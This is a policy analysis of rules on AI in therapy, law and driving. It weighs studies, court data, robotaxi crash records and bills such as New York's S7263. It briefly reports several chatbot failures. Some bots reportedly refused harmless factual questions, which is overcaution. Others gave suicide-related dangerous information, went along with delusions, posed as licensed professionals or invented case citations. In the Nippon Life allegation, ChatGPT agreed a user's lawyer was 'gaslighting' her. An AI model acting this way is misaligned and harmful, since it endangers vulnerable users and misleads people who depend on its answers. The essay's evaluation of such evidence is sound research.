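Researchers can test the route directly by sending chatbots messages from invented users in crisis. Jared Moore, Nick Haber and colleagues did this in a study presented at a 2025 conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They wrote messages with signs of suicidal thinking, delusions and other serious symptoms, and compared the answers of general models and commercial therapy bots with those of 16 human therapists. The therapists answered appropriately 93% of the time. The general models failed in roughly a fifth of cases or more, and the commercial therapy bots did worse. Some bots gave dangerous information to a user who hinted at suicide and asked for it. The models also tended to go along with delusions, which supports Evans's claim that chatbots reinforce a user's thinking.

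In a study published in *Psychiatric Services* in August 2025, Ryan McBain and colleagues had 13 clinicians rate the risk of 30 questions about suicide, then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times per chatbot. None of the three directly answered the questions with the highest risk. At the next level down, ChatGPT answered directly 78% of the time, Claude 69% and Gemini 20%. Gemini also often declined to answer harmless factual questions.

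Both studies used invented messages, so they measure the bots' answers, not what happens to users. They also tested models that companies have since replaced. A regulator who relies on such a test should ask for a repeat on the current version, which is cheap and takes days rather than years.

Long-term use is harder to study. In 2025 researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. The heaviest users were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. The researchers assigned the style of conversation at random but let people choose how much to talk, so lonely people may have talked more. The study also had no group that went without a chatbot.

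There is good evidence that some companion bots and general assistants have impersonated professionals, and that some have given dangerous answers to people in crisis. It is plausible that this has contributed to deaths, but no one knows how often.

### Trials of purpose-built therapy bots

In a 2023 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, Han Li and colleagues pooled 15 randomized trials of mental health chatbots. The bots reduced symptoms of depression by 0.64 standard deviations on average, a moderate effect, though the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.17 to 1.12. They did not clearly improve users' overall well-being. Most of the bots gave largely scripted replies, which are safer than newly generated text but less like a conversation with a therapist.

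The best-known trial of a generative therapy bot tested Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth built and trained on dialogues their own team wrote. Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues reported the results in *NEJM AI* in March 2025. They recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety or at high risk of an eating disorder, and randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot for four weeks and 104 to a waiting list.

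Among people with depression, scores on a 27-point symptom scale fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and by 2.6 on the waiting list. At eight weeks the falls were 7.9 and 4.2. Dartmouth publicized a 51% average reduction in depression symptoms, but that figure includes improvement that would have happened anyway. The trial's estimate of Therabot's own effect is the difference between the groups, about 3.5 points, which is still large for such a short treatment. Symptoms of anxiety and concerns about weight also improved.

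Comparing Therabot with a waiting list probably makes it look better than it is, because people who know they are waiting for help have less reason to expect to improve. Its developers also ran the trial, and they excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis, the users objectors worry about most.

Staff monitored Therabot's conversations with 106 users and stepped in 28 times. Fifteen of those interventions were over safety concerns, such as a user's suicidal thoughts, and 13 were to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. Supervision caught problems that an unsupervised version would have left to the user.

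A trial this size also can't rule out rare injuries. If none of *n* users suffers a given injury, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). For 106 users that is

3/106 ≈ 2.8%,

or nearly 3 users in every 100.

The trial therefore supports the limited claim that a purpose-built bot, monitored by trained staff, can reduce symptoms over a few weeks in adults who aren't in crisis. It doesn't show that such a bot is safe for teenagers, for suicidal users or without supervision. It is still evidence against the broad claim that AI therapy is harmful, and the objectors' evidence about companion bots doesn't rebut it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026) analysis blurs the distinction between therapy bots and companion bots when it justifies limits on AI in therapy partly by citing "tragic outcomes"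 from companion chatbots.

### Evidence that neither side supplied

Professional associations could have run Moore's test on the therapy products they wanted to ban. They have thousands of members who could write realistic messages and grade the answers without knowing which came from a human. They could also have asked members about clients who were hurt after using a named product, including the dates and what the bot wrote. The survey would miss users who never saw a therapist, but it would be better than a general warning.

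Objectors could also have said what would change their minds. Illinois and Nevada have no process for companies with good trial results to apply for permission. Vermont in effect provides one by exempting FDA-cleared products, although as of November 2025 the FDA had not authorized any generative AI product to treat a mental health condition. The Medical Board of California's analysis quotes a 2025 proposal by three researchers to judge these tools by evidence, safety, fidelity and legal compliance, much as psychologists already decide which human therapies have enough support. Illinois legislators could have included a similar standard in their law.

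Defenders of AI therapy also make claims that lack evidence. *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, warns that the ban could deny residents a "safe and effective treatment." The Therabot trial gives some support to the claim of effectiveness, but showing safety would require larger trials, run by people who didn't build the product, with longer follow-up and a comparison with ordinary treatment. A separate question is whether users would otherwise have had any treatment.

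Companies that run general assistants and companion bots hold the most useful data on how often harm occurs. OpenAI has published how many users show signs of suicidal intent, but not what happened to them afterwards. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test their companion chatbots and monitor them for harm to children. Independent researchers would need the chat records themselves, which they could link to hospital records with users' consent and strict privacy rules. They could then compare users whose crisis messages the bot handled well with similar users whose messages it handled badly.

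## Compare the AI with the help people would otherwise get

Evidence that an AI product injures some of its users isn't enough to justify restricting it, because the same people might do worse without it. Objectors usually compare the product with a professional, which is the right comparison only for users who would have gone to one. Many users would have had no help, because they couldn't afford a professional or get an appointment. Utah's law on therapy bots includes a test of whether a bot poses a greater risk than a licensed therapist, and a bot could fail it while leaving most of its users better off.

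### How to calculate the difference

Let *p* be the share of users who would have used a professional if the AI product didn't exist, and let *h* be the rate of harm with each kind of help. Without the product, the expected rate of harm is

p × h(professional) + (1 − p) × h(no help).

The regulator should compare this with h(AI), the rate of harm when the same people use the product. Suppose, with invented figures, that 2% of people suffer harm with a professional, 10% with no help and 5% with the AI, and that 30% of users would have gone to a professional. Without the AI, 1,000 users would suffer

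300 × 0.02 + 700 × 0.10 = 76 harms.

With the AI they suffer 1,000 × 0.05 = 50. The AI is two and a half times as dangerous as a professional, but banning it would cause 26 more harms. It does worse overall only if *p* is above

(h(no help) − h(AI)) / (h(no help) − h(professional)) = (10 − 5) / (10 − 2) = 62.5%.

The AI reduces total harms but leaves some users worse off. The 300 who would have used a professional suffer 15 harms with the AI, up from 6, while the other 700 suffer 35, down from 70. If the product could send the 300 to a professional and keep serving the 700, there would be 6 + 35 = 41 harms, fewer than with a ban or with unrestricted use. It is therefore worth measuring how often an AI product refers people to a professional.

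Incumbents have a reason to overstate *p*, the share of users who would otherwise have hired a professional, and challengers have a reason to understate it. Regulators can survey users, but it's better to check whether professionals lose clients when the product arrives. The rate of harm among people who get no help is usually the hardest figure to find, because they leave few records.

### People without a lawyer

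In American civil law, *p* is probably low. Both sides have lawyers in only about a quarter of state civil cases, according to court data that Engstrom and Knowlton cite. Low-income Americans get too little legal help, or none, with 92% of the legal problems that substantially affect them. Even fairly inexperienced lawyers charge about $300 an hour, and legal aid offices turn away half of the eligible people who ask for help.

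Going without help does measurable harm. In some courts, 90% to 95% of debt collection cases end in default judgments, which means the defendant loses by not responding. Researchers audited 100 debt cases in one county and found that 15 had significant errors that should have prevented a default judgment.

The nonprofit Upsolve wanted to train volunteers to help New Yorkers fill in the one-page form for answering a debt lawsuit. Hickey's *Access to Justice, AI, and the Unauthorized Practice of Law* reports that in September 2025 a federal appeals court lifted an order protecting the volunteers from New York's ban on unauthorized practice, and in March 2026 the trial court dismissed the case. A volunteer may be a poor substitute for a lawyer, but few people facing these suits were going to have one.

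Federal court records give a rough idea of how many people leave lawyers for chatbots. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) examined about 2.8 million civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions. The share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.3% before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to 16.9% afterwards. The average number of cases these plaintiffs filed each quarter rose from 4,152 to 6,423, while the number filed by lawyers fell from 31,654 to 30,637.

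Even if every lost lawyer-filed case had become a self-represented one, the people who switched would be only

1,017 / 2,271 ≈ 45%

of the increase. This assumes that the number of lawyer-filed cases would otherwise have stayed level. The true share may be much smaller, because in one of the two categories with the sharpest growth in self-representation, lawyers were already filing fewer cases before ChatGPT. Cohen-Sasson found no clear evidence that AI was displacing lawyers.

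AI may not have caused the whole increase either. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) compared non-prisoner cases with prisoners' petitions in 89 federal districts, since prisoners presumably had much less access to chatbots. By fiscal 2025, self-representation had risen 6.6 percentage points more among non-prisoners, or 5.7 points after an adjustment for earlier trends. AI could explain this difference, but other changes since 2022 could also have affected the two groups differently.

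### Who changes course when drafting gets cheaper

Zhang and colleagues also model the choice between hiring a lawyer, going to court alone and dropping the claim. Let *v* be the value of the claim, *c* the lawyer's fee, *d* the cost of drafting the papers oneself, and *l* and *s* the chances of winning with and without a lawyer. Going alone is the best choice when

d / s ≤ v ≤ (c − d) / (l − s).

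Suppose a lawyer costs $6,000 and wins 60% of the time, while a person alone wins 30% of the time and spends effort worth $1,500 on drafting. People with claims between $5,000 and $15,000 will represent themselves. If AI cuts the drafting cost to $600, people with claims between $2,000 and $18,000 will do so. Those with claims of $2,000 to $5,000 now go to court instead of giving up, and those with claims of $15,000 to $18,000 represent themselves instead of hiring lawyers.

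People who drop their lawyers in this model choose sensibly because they know their chances of winning, but a chatbot that sounds like a lawyer could mislead them about those chances. Someone with a $40,000 claim who believes AI has raised their chance of winning alone to 50% will expect $19,400 from going alone and $18,000 from hiring a lawyer. If their real chance is still 30%, going alone is worth $11,400, and the mistake costs them $6,600. This harm falls on people who could have had a lawyer, so it matters more when *p* is higher.

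### Trained nonlawyers compared with lawyers

Texas considered a cheaper kind of help for people without lawyers. In October 2022 its Supreme Court asked a working group how trained nonlawyers could assist low-income Texans. The group finished a plan in December 2023, and the court gave preliminary approval in August 2024. As the plan moved forward, it drew many hostile comments, including one that called the help "pseudo-representation," and by January 2025 the court had paused it. According to Engstrom and Knowlton, the critics' main argument was that the reform would hurt the people it was meant to help.

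The two scholars gathered the research on that claim, including studies based on case records, observed hearings, interviews, surveys of clients and judges, and expert grading of lawyers' and nonlawyers' work. Three sets of official figures also include people who had no help, so the formula can be applied to those figures. The harm in this case is losing the claim, and the last column gives the value of *p* above which clients as a group would have done better without the nonlawyers.

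| Claims granted | No help | Nonlawyer | Lawyer | Break-even *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security hearings, 1983 | 43.7% | 54.5% | 59% | 71% |
| Veterans' appeals, cited by the US Supreme Court in 1985 | 15.2% | 16.6% | 18.3% | 45% |
| Veterans' appeals, fiscal 2024 | 29.7% | 37.5% | 42.7% | 60% |

In each case lawyers did best, but nonlawyers still reduced losses unless a large share of their clients would otherwise have hired a lawyer. The break-even figures are valid only if the three groups brought equally strong claims, which is doubtful. Losing is also an imperfect measure of harm, since some claims deserve to fail.

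The most rigorous study, by Moorhead, Paterson and Sherr, compared lawyers with nonlawyers in England and Wales, where nonlawyers may advise on matters such as welfare benefits, debt and housing. The researchers collected data on 82,705 closed cases, had experienced lawyers grade case files on a five-point scale, sent people posing as clients to both kinds of adviser, and surveyed real clients. Nonlawyers got better results and higher grades, and 76% of their clients rated the service excellent or very good, compared with 70% of the lawyers' clients. In a separate British review of 101 wills, a quarter fell below basic standards, and lawyers' wills failed as often as other providers'.

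Nonlawyers did worse in some settings. In Wisconsin tax appeals, they understood the law but not the rules of evidence and procedure. In unemployment hearings in Washington, DC, workers without a representative won 47.6% of the time against employers with lawyers and 67.5% of the time against employers with nonlawyers. But many of the employers' nonlawyers never came to the hearing, and those who came did about as well as the lawyers. Specialized training and simple procedures seem to explain much of the nonlawyers' success.

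Engstrom and Knowlton acknowledge several limits in the evidence. No randomized trial has compared lawyers with nonlawyers, and clients may take their easier cases to nonlawyers, which would make nonlawyers look better than they are. Some of the surveys had very low response rates, including one in California that got 292 replies from 27,450 people. Researchers also know little about how well lawyers perform. The few randomized trials of legal help had mixed results. Tenants who got representation did better than those who didn't, but an offer of help from law students in unemployment cases delayed the outcome without raising the chance of winning.

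The authors favor reform and work at a Stanford center named after Deborah Rhode. Her survey with Ricca found that most enforcement officials could not recall a recent serious injury from nonlawyers. But the weaknesses the authors admit don't help their opponents much, because bar leaders have asserted harm from trained nonlawyers for years and produced little evidence of it. A president of the Florida Bar demanded "clear and compelling empirical data" that reform would bring little or no risk. Lawyers could not meet that standard either, since they wrote some of the defective wills.

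None of this shows that a chatbot is as good as a trained nonlawyer. A general chatbot may know far more law than a welfare adviser, but it can't attend a hearing, and its users may not know which facts to give it. Rebecca Sandefur, who reviewed 17 studies covering about 18,000 cases, found that lawyers had a "spectacular" effect compared with people representing themselves. Part of that effect seems to come from the lawyer being there. She told the University of Illinois that a lawyer's arrival makes a court "stop and think." A chatbot may help someone write better papers without having that effect on the court.

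### How good AI legal answers are

The best recent evidence on advice to ordinary people comes from a University of California, Berkeley study, *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026). It built conversations from 65 court decisions on the unauthorized practice of law in immigration, bankruptcy, personal injury, foreclosure and family law. Each conversation contained a description of the problem and three requests for the kind of help a court had reserved for lawyers. The study put these to 23 chatbots released between 2023 and 2026, and a language model classified the 26,910 responses.

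By the courts' standards, 58.4% of the responses contained legal advice. The rate ranged from 20% for one of Meta's models to 88.5% for one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and it was generally higher for newer models. These percentages measure how often chatbots did work reserved for lawyers, and a response could count as legal advice while being entirely correct. The automatic classification agreed less with the human labels than the two human labelers agreed with each other.

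The researchers asked four attorneys to review ten conversations each, and the attorneys found incomplete, misleading and sometimes dangerous advice. In immigration cases, the chatbots often didn't ask for essential facts, and some suggested steps that could draw the attention of officials seeking to deport the user. This harm is plausible and serious, but the sample was small, the attorneys knew they were grading chatbots, and they had no answers from lawyers or trained nonlawyers for comparison. The researchers also didn't estimate what would have happened to the same people with no advice.

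The audit also measured referrals, which matter most to people who could get a lawyer. The chatbots suggested consulting a lawyer or legal aid office in 81% of responses, and did so firmly in 61.5%. Of the 23 models, 22 referred people less often after the first request. Newer models also seemed to refer people less often, but the trend was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

Tests with a human baseline are less common. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared four AI products with lawyers on legal research questions. The AI products scored 74% to 78%, and the lawyers, working without AI, scored 69%. But the relevant issue is already identified in research questions, and ordinary users often can't identify it themselves. AI also does much worse on longer tasks. Zhang and colleagues, who work for a company that sells AI benchmarks but did not make this one, report that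 the best model Vals AI tested on complex, multi-step legal work in October 2026 fully passed only about a quarter of the tasks.

Researchers could test chatbots much as Moorhead's team tested advisers, by giving the same problem to a chatbot, a lawyer, a trained nonlawyer and a person with only a court's website. Lawyers could grade the results without knowing who produced them. Only the results from people with just the website would show the rate of harm with no help, which is usually missing.

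### What happens to AI-assisted cases in court

Cohen-Sasson comes closest to comparing AI with no help in real disputes. He studied complaints that people had filed without a lawyer in civil rights cases and a second large category of federal cases. He flagged complaints as probably written with AI by scoring how even their sentence lengths were, how varied their vocabulary was and how much they used words common in AI writing. Courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints and 53.6% of the others. The flagged complaints cited more law but did not win more often.

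This doesn't show that AI made anyone's case worse. If easier drafting leads people to bring weak claims they would otherwise have dropped, the dismissal rate will rise even if AI improves every complaint. About 79% of the flagged complaints came from people who appeared in the data for the first time, compared with 70% of the rest. The measure of AI use is also rough, and some people whose complaints weren't flagged probably used a chatbot. If more people sue and the same share of them win, more people will win.

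Invented citations are a harm that is easier to identify, since a chatbot can make up a court case and a judge can penalize the person who cites it. By late 2025 the researcher Damien Charlotin had collected more than 500 decisions involving such errors. Many of the offenders were lawyers. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting made-up cases from ChatGPT. The harm rate for professionals should therefore include the mistakes they make with AI.

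Some companies have also misled customers about what their AI can do. DoNotPay, launched in 2015, advertised "the world's first robot lawyer." The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its output was as good as a lawyer's and had not employed lawyers to check it. Under the final order of early 2025, DoNotPay paid $193,000 and may not claim that its service performs like a lawyer without evidence. The case shows that DoNotPay couldn't support its advertising, but the FTC did not measure how often its documents hurt customers. According to Hickey, one customer who sued in California said that some of the documents were unusable, and DoNotPay settled with him on undisclosed terms. A customer who believes such advertising may skip a lawyer they could afford, and so move from the group with the lowest rate of harm to one with a higher rate.

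### Costs to opponents and courts

The formula counts only harm to users, but a lawsuit also costs the other side and the court. In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in federal court in Illinois over legal help that ChatGPT gave Graciela Dela Torre. She had settled a disability claim in January 2024 and agreed to give up any further claims. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening the case, and he told her that she couldn't. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) reports Nippon's allegation that she then gave ChatGPT the lawyer's messages and asked whether he had been "gaslighting" her, that ChatGPT agreed he had, and that she fired her lawyers.

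The ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* reports Nippon's claim that she used ChatGPT to file 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements in the old case, and then to bring a new one. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* reports that courts found dozens of her motions served no legitimate legal purpose. Nippon says responding cost it $300,000, according to the Daily Journal's *ChatGPT on trial*, and wants $10.3 million in total.

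In its complaint, Nippon Life (2026) accuses OpenAI of interfering with a contract, abusing the legal process and practicing law without a license. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that ChatGPT is a tool, not a person who can practice law, and that it widens access to justice. Kalish points out that Nippon sued under a law written for unlicensed individuals and left out an Illinois law that bars corporations from providing legal services. The case was still pending in October 2026, so Nippon's account of what ChatGPT did remains an allegation.

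Dela Torre already had a professional, and on Nippon's account his advice was correct, so she belongs to the share *p*. The cost to Nippon could also outweigh benefits to many other users. In the invented example, the AI prevented 26 harms per 1,000 users. If each harm would have cost the user $5,000, the saving is $130 per user, and one dispute as expensive as Nippon's for every

$300,000 / $130 ≈ 2,300 users

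would cancel it. Nobody knows how common such disputes are. Most users with a legal question never file anything, so the real figure could be far lower, but a regulator should ask for data on opponents' costs.

Courts get more work too, since judges and clerks have to handle more filings from people who don't know the procedure. Trained human helpers may reduce that work. In Arizona, 58% of the judges who answered a survey said hearings with licensed nonlawyers took less time than hearings with people representing themselves. A chatbot that helps someone file 21 motions adds to the court's work. Some of the extra lawsuits will be justified, though, and an employer that has to pay overtime it owes has not suffered a harm that a regulator should count.

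### Robotaxis and human drivers

Robotaxis are much easier to compare with humans, because both have crash records and crashes can be counted per mile driven. Without a robotaxi, nearly every passenger would still have traveled, often with a human driver, so few belong in the "no help" group.

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, is the largest American operator of driverless cars. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the crash rates from its first 7.1 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, through October 2023, to estimated rates for human drivers in the same areas.

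| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with a reported injury | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Crashes reported to police | 2.1 | 4.7 |

A later study by the same group covered 56.7 million miles through January 2025. It found 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 39% to 99%. In another study, Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re counted two injury claims over 25.3 million miles, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers. Insurance claims are a useful check because they don't depend on whether anyone called the police.

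Waymo's staff took part in all three studies, and the human rates are estimates. Many people don't report minor crashes, so the researchers adjusted the human injury rate upward. Waymo also chose where to drive, and its cars are newer than average. The human figures include drunk drivers and teenagers, but a taxi passenger would probably otherwise ride with a sober professional, who may crash less often than the average driver. A passenger who would otherwise have taken the subway might have been even safer.

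Crash rates can also miss some dangers. In the fall of 2025 the Austin school district reported about 20 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, and Waymo recalled the software in December. The evidence on deaths is limited too. About 1.2 Americans die in crashes per 100 million miles driven, so by the 3/*n* rule a company would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was lower.

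One robotaxi company's good safety record doesn't show that another's cars are safe. In October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, then owned by General Motors, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco. Cruise later admitted to giving federal investigators a false report. A regulator should therefore require each company's full crash reports and mileage, and have an independent reviewer check them.

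Drivers' unions argue that a human on board could take over when the software fails. The Teamsters, who represent truck and delivery drivers, backed a 2023 California bill to require a trained operator in self-driving trucks weighing more than 10,000 pounds. Governor Newsom vetoed it and, a year later, a similar bill. The union has supported a broader operator requirement in Massachusetts. Requiring an operator would also remove much of the savings from automation and preserve driving jobs, so the unions have a clear interest in it.

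Waymo's record is good evidence against the claim that a robotaxi without a human operator is more dangerous than an ordinary driver. It's weak evidence about heavy trucks, which take longer to stop and mostly travel on highways, where the early Waymo data are of little use. Unions would have a stronger case if they could show that vehicles with an operator crash less often than the same vehicles without one. An operator may not be watching the road, though. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the operator behind the wheel was streaming a television show on a phone.

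## Check whether the rule fits the harm

A law requiring a human operator in every self-driving truck would apply even to trucks that crash less often than human drivers do. A cap on crashes per million miles would take only the dangerous trucks off the road. The same safety objection could lead to either rule, but the operator rule would also protect drivers' jobs from trucks that had proved safe. So even a regulator who accepts that the harm is real has to read the wording of the rule the objector wants.

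Five questions are useful here, in this order:

1. Does the rule forbid the harmful act or the whole service? A ban on made-up license numbers stops a lie, while a ban on legal advice from software also stops good advice.
2. Would a narrower rule prevent the same harm? If so, supporters should have a separate reason for the extra breadth, such as easier enforcement.
3. Does the rule bind a licensed professional who uses the same AI? A dangerous answer is just as dangerous in a clinic unless the professional catches it. An exemption for license holders makes sense only if they have to check the software's work.
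4. Does the rule set a standard that the AI could meet? Without one, the rule will exclude a product however good it becomes.
5. Does the rule expire or require a review? AI products can change within months, but a statute may stay in force for decades.

### New York's bill on chatbots and licensed professions

In March 2025, Assembly member John Zaccaro introduced a bill to make companies liable for chatbots that impersonate licensed professionals. Its earliest text, on the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A6545A* (2025) page, also barred chatbots from "providing any medical or psychological advice," including advice that a friend could legally give.

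Senator Kristen Gonzalez's version, S7263, followed in April without that clause. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) barred operators from letting a chatbot give "any substantive response, information, or advice" that would be illegal if an unlicensed person gave it. The bill covered law and many other professions, including medicine and architecture. Users could sue for actual damages, and for legal fees if the operator had broken the law willfully. Telling users they were talking to software was not a defense.

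Despite its title, the bill didn't apply only to impersonation. A chatbot could have violated it by telling a tenant how to fight an eviction, even after saying it was software and not a lawyer. The Berkeley audit found legal advice in more than half of the chatbots' responses, so the bill could have affected much of what general assistants do.

The sponsors gave two reasons for the New York bill. Yolin (2026), in *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*, quotes the stated aim that professional advice come "only by human professionals." The bill's supporting memo cited the American Psychological Association's warning about chatbots "masquerading" as therapists. Gonzalez (2026), in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, described a narrower aim. She wrote that chatbots had given users false medical license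 numbers and that their misinformation had caused harm. She also wrote that users could still get general information and advice as long as the chatbot did not present itself as a licensed professional, and that professionals could still consult AI.

The April 2025 text contained neither of those limits. There is good evidence for the harm Gonzalez described, but the text was much closer to reserving advice for humans than to preventing that harm, and reserving advice for humans is a claim about scope of practice.

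### The bar committee and the critics

Lawyers stood to gain from a ban on legal advice by chatbots, so the criticism in the New York State Bar Association's *Memorandum in Support* (2026) is more interesting than its support. The association's committee on AI issued the memorandum in January, and it does not commit the whole association. The committee had "significant concerns" about covering so many unrelated professions in one bill, which it thought would make enforcement difficult, leave companies unsure how to comply and discourage legitimate uses of AI. It urged legislators to start with the professions where health, safety or constitutional rights were most at stake, and pointed out that Illinois, Nevada and Utah had started with mental health.

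That change would have been more likely to drop architects than lawyers, whose work often involves constitutional rights. The committee didn't ask legislators to limit the bill to impersonation, and one of its edits would have expanded the definition of a chatbot to include systems that communicate through images or gestures. The memorandum warns that chatbots can mislead and harm consumers, but it gives no example of a client who was harmed.

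Critics of the bill had interests too. Oliver Roberts, who wrote Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026), runs an AI company and co-heads a law firm's AI practice. He argued that the bill would most hurt people who can't afford a lawyer and could be "a windfall for lawyers." He also objected that it left "substantive" undefined and relied on a ban on unlicensed legal practice that applies only to "any natural person," so courts would have to imagine the chatbot was human. Those last two objections can be checked against the bill and are mostly right, although courts could have used older rulings on human helpers as a guide.

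Another of his points is weaker. He thought the exemption for developers who license their technology to others would cover the makers of models such as ChatGPT. But OpenAI runs ChatGPT itself, so it would probably have counted as ChatGPT's operator. The exemption would have helped OpenAI only when another company built a chatbot on its model.

The Business Council of New York State, the state's main business lobby, said in *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)* (2026) that a physician who had AI draft clinical notes might break the law. That reading is doubtful, since a human assistant can legally draft notes for a doctor, but the bill had no exemption to settle the matter. The council asked for an exemption for professionals who use AI, a ban aimed at chatbots that claim or imply that they hold a license, and protection for operators that clearly disclose the AI and never claim a license.

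*New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, predicted that companies might filter or abandon legal and health features. The bill's defenders could reply that it let users recover only actual damages, so accurate advice would rarely have cost an operator anything. But a company can't know in advance which answers will be accurate, and dropping the feature is cheaper than defending lawsuits.

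### What the amendment changed

The Senate amended the bill on May 26, 2026. The new text, also titled New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), forbids an operator to "knowingly permit" its chatbot to impersonate a real or fictitious professional. Disclosing that the chatbot is AI is still no defense, but an operator is not liable if a user causes the impersonation by deliberately getting around its safeguards or terms of service. Enforcement moves from private plaintiffs to the attorney general, who can seek up to $15,000 a day. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) has the same wording.

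| Question | April 2025 text | May 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful act or whole service? | Whole service, including accurate advice | The act of posing as a professional |
| Would a narrower rule do? | Yes, a ban on impersonation | Probably not, if the harm is false credentials |
| Does it bind professionals using the same AI? | Unclear | Yes, since a clinic's chatbot may not pose as a doctor either |
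| Could the AI meet the standard? | Only by withholding the advice | Yes, by not posing as a professional |
| Does it expire or require review? | No | No |

The amended bill fits the harm of false credentials much better, but it doesn't cover bad advice from a chatbot that never claims a license. It also doesn't give injured users a new right to compensation. If legislators mainly worry about dangerous medical answers, they will need a different rule, perhaps one that requires testing.

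According to LegiScan's *NY S07263*, the Senate sent the bill to its Rules Committee on June 5, and it was still there in early September. On June 1, the Assembly version reached the last stage before a floor vote. New York bills lapse when the two-year session ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce this one in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

### Narrower and wider alternatives

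A ban on impersonation is about the narrowest rule available. California already has one in AB 489, which bars AI companies from implying that a licensed person is giving the care.

**Disclosure** adds a duty to tell users what they are dealing with. After a Texas ruling that a kit of legal forms and instructions was unauthorized practice of law, the legislature exempted software with a clear statement that it is no substitute for an attorney (Berman, *Colorado policy could shield AI from complaints regarding unauthorized practice of law*). Disclosure costs companies little, but it doesn't improve the advice, and a warning to see a lawyer is of little use to someone who can't afford one.

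**Liability for injury** leaves the product on sale and makes the company pay for the damage. California's SB 1119, for example, lets children sue if a companion chatbot harms them. Legislators don't have to predict which products will be dangerous, which helps because the software changes so fast. But compensation comes only after the injury, and the victim has to know about the injury and prove what caused it.

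Colorado **limits enforcement**. In September 2025 its Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel, which pursues unauthorized practice of law, decided to give low priority to cases against developers of legal-help software. The developers must work under lawyers' supervision and disclose that they aren't lawyers. The policy, which ends after three years, is meant to help people who represent themselves, such as tenants in disputes with landlords.

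The policy doesn't make the software legal. In September guidance, the Colorado Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel (2026) wrote that such services could still be unauthorized practice, but that it considers "harm or potential harm to consumers" when deciding whether to prosecute. Developers therefore have to trust the office's judgment, and the policy may not stop a private suit like Nippon Life's against OpenAI.

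Jessica Yates, who heads the office, says in IAALS's *Prosecutorial Guidance and Non-Prosecution Policies* that the policy gives regulators a chance "to learn from what happens in practice." IAALS, a legal reform institute at the University of Denver, is helping other states write similar policies. The office will learn much more if developers report how their users' cases turn out than if it waits for complaints.

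**Licensing the AI service** lets a regulator set conditions for entering the market. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates law firms in England and Wales, authorized Garfield AI, a firm that uses AI to help small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. The regulator checked how the firm would review the quality of its work, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. The software may not suggest case law, where the regulator saw a high risk of invented citations, and it needs the client's approval for each step.

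The regulator licensed the firm, not the software, and named solicitors are responsible for what the software does. The firm must also carry insurance, so an injured client has someone to claim against. These arrangements answer Public Citizen's objection that software holds no license and has no professional duties. The ban on suggesting case law is a good example of a narrow restriction, because it removes the feature most likely to go wrong and leaves the rest of the service available.

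A licensing system can keep small companies out if its requirements cost too much. Approval of one firm for one simple type of claim is also weak evidence of how a regulator would treat software for divorces or criminal cases.

### Human sign-off and the AMA's 2026 policies

A human sign-off rule requires a licensed person to approve an AI system's decision before it takes effect. At the American Medical Association's meeting in June 2026, a committee recommended that the AMA seek laws against using AI "as an independent diagnostic or prescriptive tool" or as a substitute for a physician in managing care, which is close to a ban.

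The delegates adopted conditions instead, according to the preliminary record in the American Medical Association's *Final Report of Reference Committee B* (2026). AI that works autonomously or semiautonomously must have "transparent, auditable data demonstrating safety and efficacy," comply with rules such as those on liability and documentation, and preserve continuity of care. It must also be part of a physician-led team and work "at the direction of the treating physician."

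A product could meet the requirement for safety data, but it would still need a physician's direction no matter how good the data were, so the policy would never allow independent use. The requirement for a physician's direction would apply to a routine refill as well as to a cancer diagnosis. In Utah, it would rule out the stage at which Doctronic's software renews prescriptions without a physician's review, even if a trial found that the software missed fewer drug interactions than clinics do.

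The delegates left room for a later change by asking the AMA to study how governments might regulate and license autonomous AI. The study will also cover the "potential impact on the profession," which is a legitimate concern for a professional body but not a safety concern.

The American Medical Association makes more detailed demands of insurers in *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*. It opposes letting AI replace physicians' review of coverage decisions, and it wants audits every year and after any significant change to the model, its training data or the clinical guidelines. Regulators could reasonably ask for the same audits of the AI that physicians use themselves.

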